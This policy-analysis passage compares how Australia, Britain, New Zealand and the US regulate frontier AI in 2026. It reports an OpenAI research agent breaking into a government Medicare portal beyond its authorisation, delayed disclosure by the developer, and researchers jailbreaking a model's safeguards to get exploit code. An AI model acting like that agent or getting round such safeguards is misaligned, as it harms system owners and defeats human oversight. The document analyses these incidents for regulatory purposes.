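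### A change of course in July

On 15 July 2026 Albanese announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI, with a bill to follow early in 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* called the announcement a significant change of policy. In the speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese warned that if Australia hung back "others will write the rules" and might not keep to them. He rejected reliance on foreign rules, at least in words, although he also wanted Australia to learn from other countries.

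He argued that Australia had leverage because AI companies need land, energy and computing power, and Australia could set terms for supplying them. A country that only buys chatbots has to rely on the size of its market for leverage.

The standards had little to do with model safety at this stage. The media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, also titled *AI in Australia's interests*, focused on data centres' use of power and water, and on artists' control over the use of their work in training. Its only commitment on safety was that the government would set out its priorities for consumers in the coming weeks.

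Albanese opened the speech by praising Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, as something Australia had built for itself. Nobody in the government knew that OpenAI's agent had got into a Medicare portal 26 days earlier. The breach therefore cannot explain why Australia decided to legislate on AI, but it helps explain why the planned law now covers the conduct of frontier developers.

### Ninety-two days

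Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. In June, OpenAI was internally running an agent to research medical spending, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. On 19 June it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

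| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the Medicare portal | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 9 |

OpenAI found the incident when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face break-in, according to its 28 September apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It then waited about a month before writing to Services Australia, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

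The email arrived at 2.42 a.m., and staff found it almost 36 hours later in their daily check of the inbox, although the agency has a round-the-clock security operations centre. On 15 September they confirmed a vulnerability in the portal. The AI Safety Institute, whose job includes monitoring the risks of advanced models, heard about the incident only when the prime minister's office did.

Albanese made the breach public the following week. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that, as of 25 September, the laws planned for 2027 might include a duty to report such breaches. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reported that OpenAI conceded it should have told the government promptly.

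### What foreign law gave Australia

Foreign law probably gave Australia no right to a warning. SB 53 requires reports to go to a Californian office, covers only far more serious harm than the Medicare breach, and excludes some incidents during testing. The EU's reporting duty, as the Commission interprets it, depends on an effect in the European market. Neither law requires the developer to notify the government of the country where the damage occurs.

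Product rules that apply only once a model goes on sale could not have prevented this kind of harm either, because OpenAI was running the agent internally. The portal would have been no safer even if every chatbot sold in Australia had met European standards.

It is unclear whether OpenAI told any foreign authority about the Medicare breach before it wrote to Services Australia. It did inform the EU's AI Office about a separate incident involving Hugging Face. Either answer is bad for a country that relies on foreign regulation. If officials in Brussels or Sacramento knew in August, the news did not reach Canberra, since Albanese said his government learned of the breach almost three months after it happened. If they did not know, Australia depended entirely on OpenAI's decision to write.

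An agreement with the European Commission to share confidential information would have helped Australia only if the Commission had known about the breach first. Pressure from Brussels may have led OpenAI to act sooner, since the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, but that is a guess.

Australia may gain more from changes inside OpenAI. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that extra monitoring now lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it should not, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). This monitoring is currently voluntary. If California made it compulsory, as OpenAI asked in August, that would protect Australia better than any right to receive reports.

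Prime Minister Albanese drew a similar lesson, stressing the need for global safeguards (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*).

### Would an Australian law have helped?

There is a fairly strong case that the shelved guardrails would have made little difference. OpenAI disclosed the breach and offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence. A developer that never searched its old runs would have had nothing to disclose, so a harsh response to OpenAI could discourage others from searching theirs.

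The direct harm was also small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, personal information or credentials. Albanese called the direct implications minor but said the breach was serious and "completely unacceptable".

Australia was responsible for the portal's weakness. A criminal could have found the same flaw and would not have told the agency. Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reported that auditors had already judged Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". The agency had accepted ten recommendations from the Australian National Audit Office. In October the government had to take down and patch several more websites after researchers abroad used AI to find flaws in a widely used programming language. Rules for AI developers, whether foreign or domestic, would not have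 fixed these systems.

The 2024 guardrails might not have applied to the breach. The department proposed them for those "developing and deploying AI in Australia in high-risk settings", and a researcher's agent being trialled at an American company does not clearly fit that description. A bill would also have had to pass and take effect by June 2026. Shelving the guardrails left Australia somewhat less prepared, but it is hard to argue that it caused the breach or the delay.

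A duty to report would have shortened only part of the 92-day delay. OpenAI did not record the incident until 54 days had passed, so it could not have reported it before then. It took another 29 days to write to the Australian government. A 15-day limit like California's would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent one, and the five-day limit in the EU's Code of Practice would have required one by 17 August. The last nine days passed inside the government, and a law could have saved some of them by designating a recipient who checks messages at night.

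A reporting duty might have saved two to five of the thirteen weeks. That would have made little difference here because, as far as OpenAI could tell, the agent did not keep its access to the portal. It could matter a great deal if an agent copied patients' records or left a way back in.

The prime minister's department (PM&C) found in its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* that OpenAI's disclosure was inadequate in both timing and method. The government's procedures worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise this new kind of incident, so nobody considered the wider consequences early on. The reviewers thought the breach mattered less for its immediate effects than for showing how unprepared Australia was. They expect more incidents, and note that OpenAI and Anthropic have since revealed comparable ones outside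 Australia.

The gap in foreign law was the same on 20 June as on 18 June, but the breach made it more visible and changed who would be blamed for ignoring it. A regulatory commons, in Buzbee's sense, tends to end this way. Australian ministers had faced few consequences for inaction until the breach showed the public whom to hold responsible.

### The November plan

On 10 November the government announced a dedicated regulator for AI safety. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security throughout development and deployment, and rapidly notify the government of incidents, or face significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). The AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that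 ministers accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly.

On paper this goes further than California, which dropped compulsory outside evaluation from SB 53. It would also cover the conduct that foreign law did not, because its security duties would apply at every stage of development, including while an agent is still in training.

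The government's leverage over foreign companies comes from their wish to do business in Australia. Associated Press' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the standards would apply to every frontier developer that wants to operate there. A developer with no Australian business could still lose control of an agent that breaks into an Australian system, and the new regulator could do little about it. Strict duties might also lead a company to leave the country or delay its products, as some have done in Europe. That risk looks modest for the reporting duty, since Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support one. It will be greater for independent evaluation, which takes time before a release and may reveal things a company would rather keep private.

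Australia is trying to gain more leverage over frontier AI developers by hosting their work. The review recommended encouraging them to set up research, training and safety work in the country for that explicit purpose. In October the parliamentary committee went further, proposing that security agencies get early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia. In its final report in November, the committee again called for conditions on companies that train advanced models there, along with investment in data centres, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports more than 40 recommendations, including one for a safety regulator.

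However, hosting would give Australia a reason to go easy on the developers, and the country would have to guard any model weights stored there.

Skilled staff are the other constraint. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from, and how anyone would know they were competent. If the three-country model is right about costs, Australia will pay nearly as much for its institute as a lead regulator would, but the institute will protect a much smaller domestic population.

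Reliance could still lower that cost. The Australian law could accept safety frameworks or risk reports that developers have already written for California or the EU, leaving the institute free to study what foreign regulators have no reason to examine, such as risks to Australian government systems. Medsafe similarly accepts foreign reviews of medicines and keeps its own staff for monitoring side effects. The announcement did not settle this, and the bill is not due in parliament until 2027.

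If the law passes in this form, it will also benefit other countries. For example, an Australian regulator that learns of an escaped agent could warn other governments. No government gave Australia such a warning in June.

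## Britain and New Zealand: testing, existing law and other countries' rules

Britain and New Zealand both accept foreign approvals of medicines, and by early December 2026 neither had a law aimed at frontier developers. Otherwise they have little in common on AI. Britain runs one of the best-known public bodies for testing advanced models and has spent two years postponing a law to go with it. New Zealand has no such body, but its ministers have explained in writing why they follow other countries.

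### Britain's postponed bill

Labour won the 2024 general election promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, and that December the government was still working on a bill. Early in 2025 ministers delayed it, partly to align with the new Trump administration. Aligning with the United States has since become a weaker reason for not having a law, because California, New York and Illinois now each have one.

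In autumn 2026 the British government sent conflicting signals. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported on 8 October that the government could not agree how far rules should go or which risks they should address. Four days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (UK Cabinet Office, 2026), proposed using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which protects services such as hospitals and utilities, to require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses. The government then tabled a clause that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

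By December ministers had become more cautious. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government wanted common international safeguards before it introduced a dedicated law, and hoped to secure them while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed a law. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (2026) reports that he also opposed a legal duty to have models independently tested before release, and thought no country could pass such a law alone. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) quotes him as saying that removing AI's risks is "not as easy" as legislating.

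Reynolds is partly right that a British law would have limited reach. A House of Commons committee that wants much more regulation accepts that companies in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. But its chair, Liam Byrne, points out that Parliament can set terms for AI sold in Britain, as the EU does for AI sold in Europe. Such a law could change the version of a model that a British hospital buys, though not the version that an attacker abroad uses.

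### How likely developers are to leave

Whether Reynolds is right about access depends on how likely developers are to withdraw. In the three-country model a regime costs 30, mostly for expertise, and Britain has already paid for much of that expertise. Suppose a law would now cost another 10 and add protection worth 15, while frontier AI services are worth 50 a year to British users. If the developers stay, Britain gains 5. If they leave for a year, it loses 60, made up of the 50 in services and the 10 spent on the law. The law is worth passing only if the chance that they leave is below one in 13.

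Companies have usually delayed products rather than left the market. If they held back everything for three months, Britain would lose 12.5 in services and end the year 7.5 worse off, so the law would leave Britain better off on average as long as the chance of this was below 40%. Even under the EU's stricter enforcement, the four big developers in the GovAI study delayed or withheld only about a tenth of their models. Reynolds's fear is reasonable for a small market acting alone, but the record supports it less than he suggests.

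Australia will soon provide better evidence, because it has fewer people than Britain and plans to make independent evaluation compulsory. If developers stay there, British ministers will find it harder to argue that the same duty would drive developers out of a larger market.

### The AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, under the name AI Safety Institute. The taskforce it grew out of started with £100 million, and by 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff. It tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, before and after release. It also publishes methods and tools that others can use, including Inspect, its free software for running such tests.

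In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results. More recently, Constantin reports, the institute found that two OpenAI tools had passed its hardest hacking test in five hours. The government of Kenya or New Zealand can use such a finding to decide how urgently to repair its own computers, without running the test itself.

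All this depends on the companies' consent. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the report from Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, stresses that AISI is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or learn of an incident, or that anyone will act if the institute and the developer disagree about a model's safety. The committee identified ten gaps in British oversight, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, require incident reports or stop a release.

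The institute may now need more than a developer's consent to test a model. In October it began testing the latest generation of models after working with both the developers and the US government.

### Free-riding or payment in kind

Britain gets some protection from duties that the EU and California impose, and pays nothing towards enforcing them. In return, it supplies testing that those governments need, because the EU's AI Office has few evaluators and California does not require outside evaluation. When a developer fixes a flaw that AISI has found, people in the EU and California can benefit too. Britain therefore relies on other regulators without simply free-riding on them.

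This contribution is insecure, though, because the companies being tested can end it. It also gives the government a reason not to legislate. Constantin cites a Guardian report that officials fear a new regulator could end AISI's early access to American tools. As long as that fear keeps Britain from legislating, the EU bears the political consequences of confronting the companies, including the risk of a trade dispute with Washington, while Britain stays on good terms with them.

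Britain would probably fund some testing even if nobody else benefited, because its own security services use the results and the committee sees a chance to export AI assurance, the business of checking claims about AI systems. Like the American prosecutors in Verdier's account, Britain collects private rewards for work that also helps others. That makes the testing more likely to continue, but it is weak evidence about whether Britain will add legal duties, which would bring it fewer such rewards.

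### A law that accepts foreign assurances

*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) summarises the conclusions of a group of experts convened by the University of Oxford. The experts recommended a British law that would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where possible and keep a power to prevent harm directly in an emergency. The law would cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. The experts also suggested offering developers of open-weight models free evaluations and safety certificates, to draw them into the system.

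This would be recognition in the sense used for medicines, and it addresses much of Reynolds's worry. A developer that has already written a safety framework and a risk report for the EU could send the British government the same documents, so it would have little reason to leave Britain over the duty to provide them.

The main difficulty is that foreign regulators rarely issue a decision that Britain could accept. The FDA approves individual drugs, but neither the AI Office nor California approves individual models. British officials could learn that the Commission had not restricted a model after six months on sale in Paris, but that is much weaker evidence than an approval. They would need the AI Office to formally endorse an assessment, and an agreement that let them read the confidential parts.

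The arrangement could also become circular. If a developer supports its report to the AI Office with results from AISI, and Britain then accepts the office's favourable view as independent assurance, Britain would be relying on its own tests. Medicines agencies avoid this by refusing to rely on approvals that rest on another agency's work, and a British AI law would need a similar rule.

The emergency power would work best against a product on sale in Britain, which a minister could order off the market. Like Australia's planned regulator, it could do little about an escaped agent whose developer did no business there. Officials would also have to recognise an emergency quickly, and the AI Security Institute makes Britain better prepared to do so than most countries.

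Caputo and colleagues concede that no state can build a system of mutual assurances alone. They also wanted Britain to act while the field was "relatively empty" so that others would copy its law. The EU and three American states have since filled much of that space. Britain has therefore lost some of its chance to lead, but there are more foreign rules it could accept than in 2024.

### The CE mark

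Britain already relies on foreign rules in this way for ordinary goods. Manufacturers use the CE mark to declare that a product meets EU requirements. After leaving the EU, Britain created its own mark, UKCA, and planned to stop accepting the European one. It postponed the change several times, and in 2024 it passed regulations to keep accepting the CE mark indefinitely under 21 sets of product rules, covering goods from toys to machinery.

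This passes the strictest of the three tests for deliberate reliance, because a British legal instrument refers to the foreign rules. Ministers' main reason was to spare businesses the cost of certifying goods twice, so the policy is about trade as well as safety. Britain has no vote on the EU rules it accepts, and the EU stopped accepting certificates from British testing bodies when Britain left the single market. But British officials still remove dangerous products from sale, and a 2025 act lets ministers either keep following EU rules as they change or diverge from them.

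The precedent is of limited use for frontier AI. Under the AI Act, the CE mark goes on high-risk systems, such as certain AI components in machinery, but not on general-purpose models, so the model behind a chatbot has no mark for Britain to accept. The PIP implants also showed that a mark protects buyers only if someone checks that the product matches its paperwork. Britain has the staff to check AI models this way but no legal right to demand access to them.

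### New Zealand's reasons

New Zealand's Labour cabinet agreed in July 2023 to explore opportunities to help develop multilateral AI governance tools (New Zealand Cabinet Office, *Additional Item*, 2023). The centre-right coalition that took office later that year kept the international element and ruled out a dedicated AI law for the time being.

In *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a cabinet committee paper, New Zealand's Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, Judith Collins, gave two reasons for preferring existing law to an AI Act. Privacy, consumer and human rights laws already apply to any technology, and Parliament can update them. Rules based on predicted uses or speculative harms could also be too broad and hold back productivity. If New Zealand did need to intervene, she wrote, it should "draw on international actions". Taking part in international discussions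 would help it become a "fast follower" and reassure the public that the government was paying attention.

A second paper, *Going for Growth* (Office of the Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology, 2025), proposed a commitment that New Zealand's rules would be "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD". This limits how strict New Zealand's rules may be without setting a minimum. If every rich country made the same promise, none could be the first to tighten its rules. But the limit rises when others legislate, so once Australia passes its planned law, New Zealand could match it and still keep the promise, if it counts Australia as a comparator.

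*New Zealand’s Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by the country's business ministry (MBIE), argues that New Zealand should adopt foreign models instead of building its own, since developing one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Businesses would get the latest technology "without bearing the full cost of development". The strategy adopts the OECD's AI principles, which cover areas including safety, transparency and accountability, and says they require no regulation beyond existing law. Countries that sign up to the principles are strongly expected to follow them, but no one enforces them.

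Ministers openly rely on foreign developers and say they will follow good foreign rules in time. They do not argue that the AI Act or SB 53 protects New Zealanders in the meantime, or analyse how far it does. The Privacy Commissioner, who agreed that the country did not yet need an AI-specific law, complained in the 2025 paper that he had yet to see work showing where existing regulation worked well and where it left gaps. No New Zealand law gives effect to a foreign AI assessment. New Zealand may be free-riding on frontier oversight, but it has not documented a decision to do so, whereas it has for medicines.

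### What New Zealand saves, contributes and can influence

New Zealand immediately saves almost the whole cost of a regulatory regime. Both cabinet papers recorded no immediate financial implications. The three-country model suggests that fully copying the British or European arrangements would cost a country this small more than it could gain.

New Zealand contributes to international discussions. It joined the AI safety summit that South Korea hosted in 2024, and it will chair the 2027 meeting of Digital Nations, a group of digitally advanced governments. The largest joint AI project in its strategy, a $12 million programme with Singapore, studies healthy ageing. None of this involves testing frontier models or investigating incidents, and a country without a testing body has few experts to lend to countries that do this work.

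New Zealand has correspondingly little say in foreign AI rules. It belongs to the OECD but has no vote in Brussels or Sacramento, where governments write the binding rules. In the 2026 election campaign, the New Zealand Labour Party's *Making AI work for NZ* (2026) called for the country to set its own rules and have a say in those that govern its future. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, reports that researchers wanted domestic oversight and a stronger voice abroad because a global pact to restrain AI would be hard to secure.

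Existing law does more against everyday harm. In November the Commerce Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, published guidance telling businesses that they remain responsible for decisions made with AI. According to Xinhua's *New Zealand regulator issues AI guidance for businesses* (2026), the commission focuses on the effect on consumers and markets, not the technology. This approach is close to what Hacker and colleagues advise for deployer states, but it gives no official the right to ask a foreign developer for its test results.

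A narrow law can sometimes get a foreign company to do more. The Deepfake Digital Harm and Exploitation Bill, proposed by an ACT member of parliament, passed its first reading in May. X promised to stop Grok generating certain images wherever they are illegal. If the bill becomes law and covers those images, New Zealanders should get that block too.

### The case for a small country waiting

A small country has few people who can test advanced AI, and those who work in a testing laboratory are not available to advise hospitals or government departments. New Zealand's strategy describes a shortage of AI expertise and strong competition from abroad for skilled workers. The country also has little leverage over AI developers, who would lose little revenue by leaving a market of about five million people.

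Waiting also helps a country avoid the mistakes in early laws. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and a country that had copied it in 2025 would have copied that gap. A country that waits can adopt the corrected version and pay only to adapt and enforce it.

But a fast follower needs someone to watch what other countries do, and it must be willing to act. In 2024 New Zealand's foreign ministry was tracking other countries' AI policies. Yet in October 2026 David Seymour, who leads ACT, one of the governing parties, was still calling for "somebody in government who is monitoring offshore developments", according to News Wire's *AI policy in New Zealand's 2026 election, party by party* (2026). National, the largest governing party, did not want a separate AI office or safety agency. Labour and the Greens each promised an AI office in the prime minister's department, though Labour's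 technology spokesperson could not say what its plan would cost. Such an office would make the waiting strategy easier to defend, because without one the government would struggle to notice that a lead regulator had weakened a rule or that Australia had learned of an escaped agent.

The election on 7 November did not settle the matter. Inquisitr's *New Zealand PM Luxon's coalition falls a seat short of majority* (2026) reports that the governing parties won 65 of 130 seats and the centrist Opportunity Party won seven. Without a deal, the country would have to vote again (CNA, *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls just short of majority*, 2026).

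Whoever is in government, New Zealand could cheaply have a few officials read what developers publish under Californian and European law, and could ask Britain and Australia to pass on findings and warnings. It could also offer to share the cost of Australia's new regulator in return for a vote on its standards. The two countries already run a joint food standards agency this way.

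## The United States: the export order on Anthropic's models, June 2026

In June 2026, British users lost access to Anthropic's two most capable models because the American government had acted against the company. British ministers fear that regulation by Parliament would lead developers to withdraw their models, but no British law caused this loss. A country that relies on others to oversee frontier AI also lets them make decisions about which models its people can use.

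Export controls require a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's home country, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted organisations. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against such use, while Mythos 5 has fewer so that defenders can use it to find weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying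 to defeat Fable's safeguards before the launch.

Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily for everyone. On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for all users. Its older models stayed online.

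Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it cleared Mythos 5 for a list of organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that it blocks Amazon's technique over 99% of the time. The company also promised the US government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It agreed to work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

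The severity of the flaw is still disputed. Anthropic reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but some of the officials involved later came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading because GPT-5.5 had the same abilities, according to a New York Times report cited in Théodore Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*. But Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported.

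### Sorting people by nationality

A developer can roughly estimate a user's location from their internet connection, but not their nationality. Even checking passports would not have been enough in June, because the American rules do not count permanent residents as foreign. A French engineer living in Boston as a permanent resident could have used Fable 5, but a French colleague visiting for the week could not.

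Many people also use a model without signing in to the developer's website. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns companies to look for sales software, coding tools and automated agents that send requests to Claude in the background. If an insurer in Ohio had built its claims system on Fable 5, someone would have had to find out the nationality of every employee who used it.

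The order failed to divide the market partly because it took effect at once. With several months to prepare, Anthropic could have verified users' identities, as banks do. More simply, the 26 June letter named the approved organisations and let their foreign employees use Mythos 5 too. That works for a few hundred organisations that the developer has already vetted, but not for a product that, according to Anthropic, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

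Because Anthropic could not separate its foreign customers from its American ones, a rule about foreigners also cut off Americans. This is non-divisibility, the condition that Bradford thought did most to spread European rules. Here it gave foreign users some protection against a long ban, because an order that also deprives American companies of their best software is hard to maintain.

That protection depends on how officials word the order. If Commerce had barred use outside the United States instead of use by foreigners, Anthropic could probably have complied by blocking foreign internet connections, and most Americans would have noticed little. Greenberg Traurig also advises companies to review their controls on foreign staff now, in case the government restricts other models. As more companies do so, a ban by nationality will become easier to enforce.

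### What foreign users got and what they lost

The shutdown probably did little to protect foreigners. If Anthropic's tests are right, an attacker in any country could have found the same flaws with another model.

The new classifier is a more lasting benefit, since Anthropic sells the same version of Fable 5 worldwide and applied the classifier to it. A bank in Nairobi is therefore as well protected as one in Chicago against criminals who try Amazon's technique on Fable 5. This fits the three-country model's prediction that a leader would want safeguards against cyberattacks to apply everywhere.

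Foreign users also share the drawbacks of the stricter safeguard. Anthropic concedes that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and passes them to a weaker model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found that the returned model refused to answer basic biology questions.

The shutdown lasted only eighteen days, so its cost was modest. In the earlier example, frontier AI services were worth 50 a year to British users. Losing all of them for that long would have cost about 2.5, and the real loss was smaller because older Claude models and competing products still worked. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) also judged the short-run economic damage to Europe modest, except for some cyberdefence work. Within a week, more than 100 senior American and allied security experts signed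 an open letter asking for an end to the restrictions, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

The order was as abrupt for Americans as for anyone else, but they could challenge it. Members of Congress questioned Kessler in public, and on 23 June a company sued in Washington. The company has a serious argument, because Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside export controls, and someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the technology behind it. Harvard Law Review considers the order's legal basis novel and uncertain.

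Foreign governments could only lobby against the controls. Britain's institute had helped to test the safeguards before the launch, but this did not give Britain a say when the administration decided they were inadequate. The administration reportedly consulted no ally before that decision. Allied pressure may have helped to end the controls, but its effect is hard to judge because Commerce lifted them after Anthropic changed its safeguards.

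### How allies responded

French politicians reacted most loudly, competing to denounce dependence on America as they prepared for the 2027 presidential election. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that others could unplug it. President Macron told the Americans that the order was bad for business, because nobody would buy their AI if they feared losing it at any moment.

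European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the order further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission was already promoting that goal, and had published a package of laws to strengthen Europe's cloud, chip and AI industries nine days earlier.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national security. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed the country's regulatory approach for putting safety ahead of building competitive AI.

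The policy researcher Andrea Renda told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members, including Canada, were "quite annoyed and upset". A former American official called it absurd that Washington would let advanced chips go to China but stop Canadians from using a leading model inside the United States. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian developer, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with American technology where they could and build around it where they could not (*Trump puts allies on notice*).

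Most of these politicians treated the order as an interruption of supply, and few asked whether it had made their citizens safer. One exception was Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, who argued that Europe was better off without the two models because their safeguards were inadequate. Her position implies that Europe should give up a tool its hospitals and banks could use to find their own weaknesses, even though attackers elsewhere might still get something similar.

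The episode gave governments a stronger reason to pay for AI models and data centres than for inspectors. A European model would reduce the harm from another American export order, but it would not help anyone judge whether an American model is safe.

### Trusted partners

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that they were discussing a scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. The partners might be countries or companies, and the Europeans talked mainly to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*.

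Macron said he expected progress on broadening access within weeks. In their more limited joint statement, the leaders asked finance officials, regulators and security experts to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). According to Chatham House's *Macron’s Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), the summit did not address the use of American and Chinese AI in other countries' jurisdictions.

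Since then, allies have mostly gained access through the developers' own programmes, subject to American approval. Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, gives selected organisations Mythos for defensive work. It began in April with a small, mainly American group and later grew to about 200 members, including NATO. Membership gives allied governments no say in whether Washington shuts down a model.

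The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited about five months to join.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | ENISA's position |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic shares a preview of Mythos with selected partners | No access |
| End of May | Anthropic offers ENISA a place in Project Glasswing | Negotiating security terms |
| 12 June | Commerce issues its order | No access |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | Still no access |
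| By 10 September | Anthropic has admitted ENISA | Testing Mythos 5, but not the newer 5.1 |

The American order accounts for only 18 days of this wait. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the Commission had sought access for weeks without success before the order. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The offer in May led to long negotiations about the nature and scope of access. On 1 July the Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access" (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).

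Washington may still have contributed to the delay after June, because Anthropic said it was coordinating with the government over which foreign partners to admit. But a company and a public agency can also take months to agree terms without Washington's involvement. OpenAI had been quicker, giving the Commission access to its model GPT-5.5-Cyber by 1 July.

The EU's legal powers may have helped ENISA get access, which became public about five weeks after the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act in August. Regnier had said that the Office would then make sure it got Mythos if it needed to. But Anthropic had never put Mythos 5 on general sale in Europe, so it could have argued that the Act did not apply.

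CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) concludes from ENISA's weeks of petitioning for access that a regulator that must ask permission to see a threat isn't shaping anything. It argues that the AI Office should be able to test models' hacking abilities itself. The EU has started work on a similar capability, a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The platform will be of little use for testing the newest models unless developers supply them.

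A regulator that depends on a company for access could also become reluctant to confront it. There is no clear sign of that in Brussels, since the AI Office had begun formally questioning developers before ENISA's access became public.

### Protection or leverage

The June order can be read as a home regulator protecting people in every country. The government thought a model was dangerous and got it withdrawn worldwide, even though much of the burden fell on American users and an American company. Christakis considers this reading more plausible than the European claim of a "kill switch" aimed at allies. He argues that the administration wanted the models offline for everyone but had no law that clearly let it order a recall. Export controls were the quickest tool available, and by design they apply to foreigners.

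If Christakis is right, the United States used trade law to fill a gap in its safety law. In that case, as he points out, restricting access by nationality made little sense as a safety measure. It would have stopped a French security team from using the model to repair a hospital's computers but left an American criminal free to use it.

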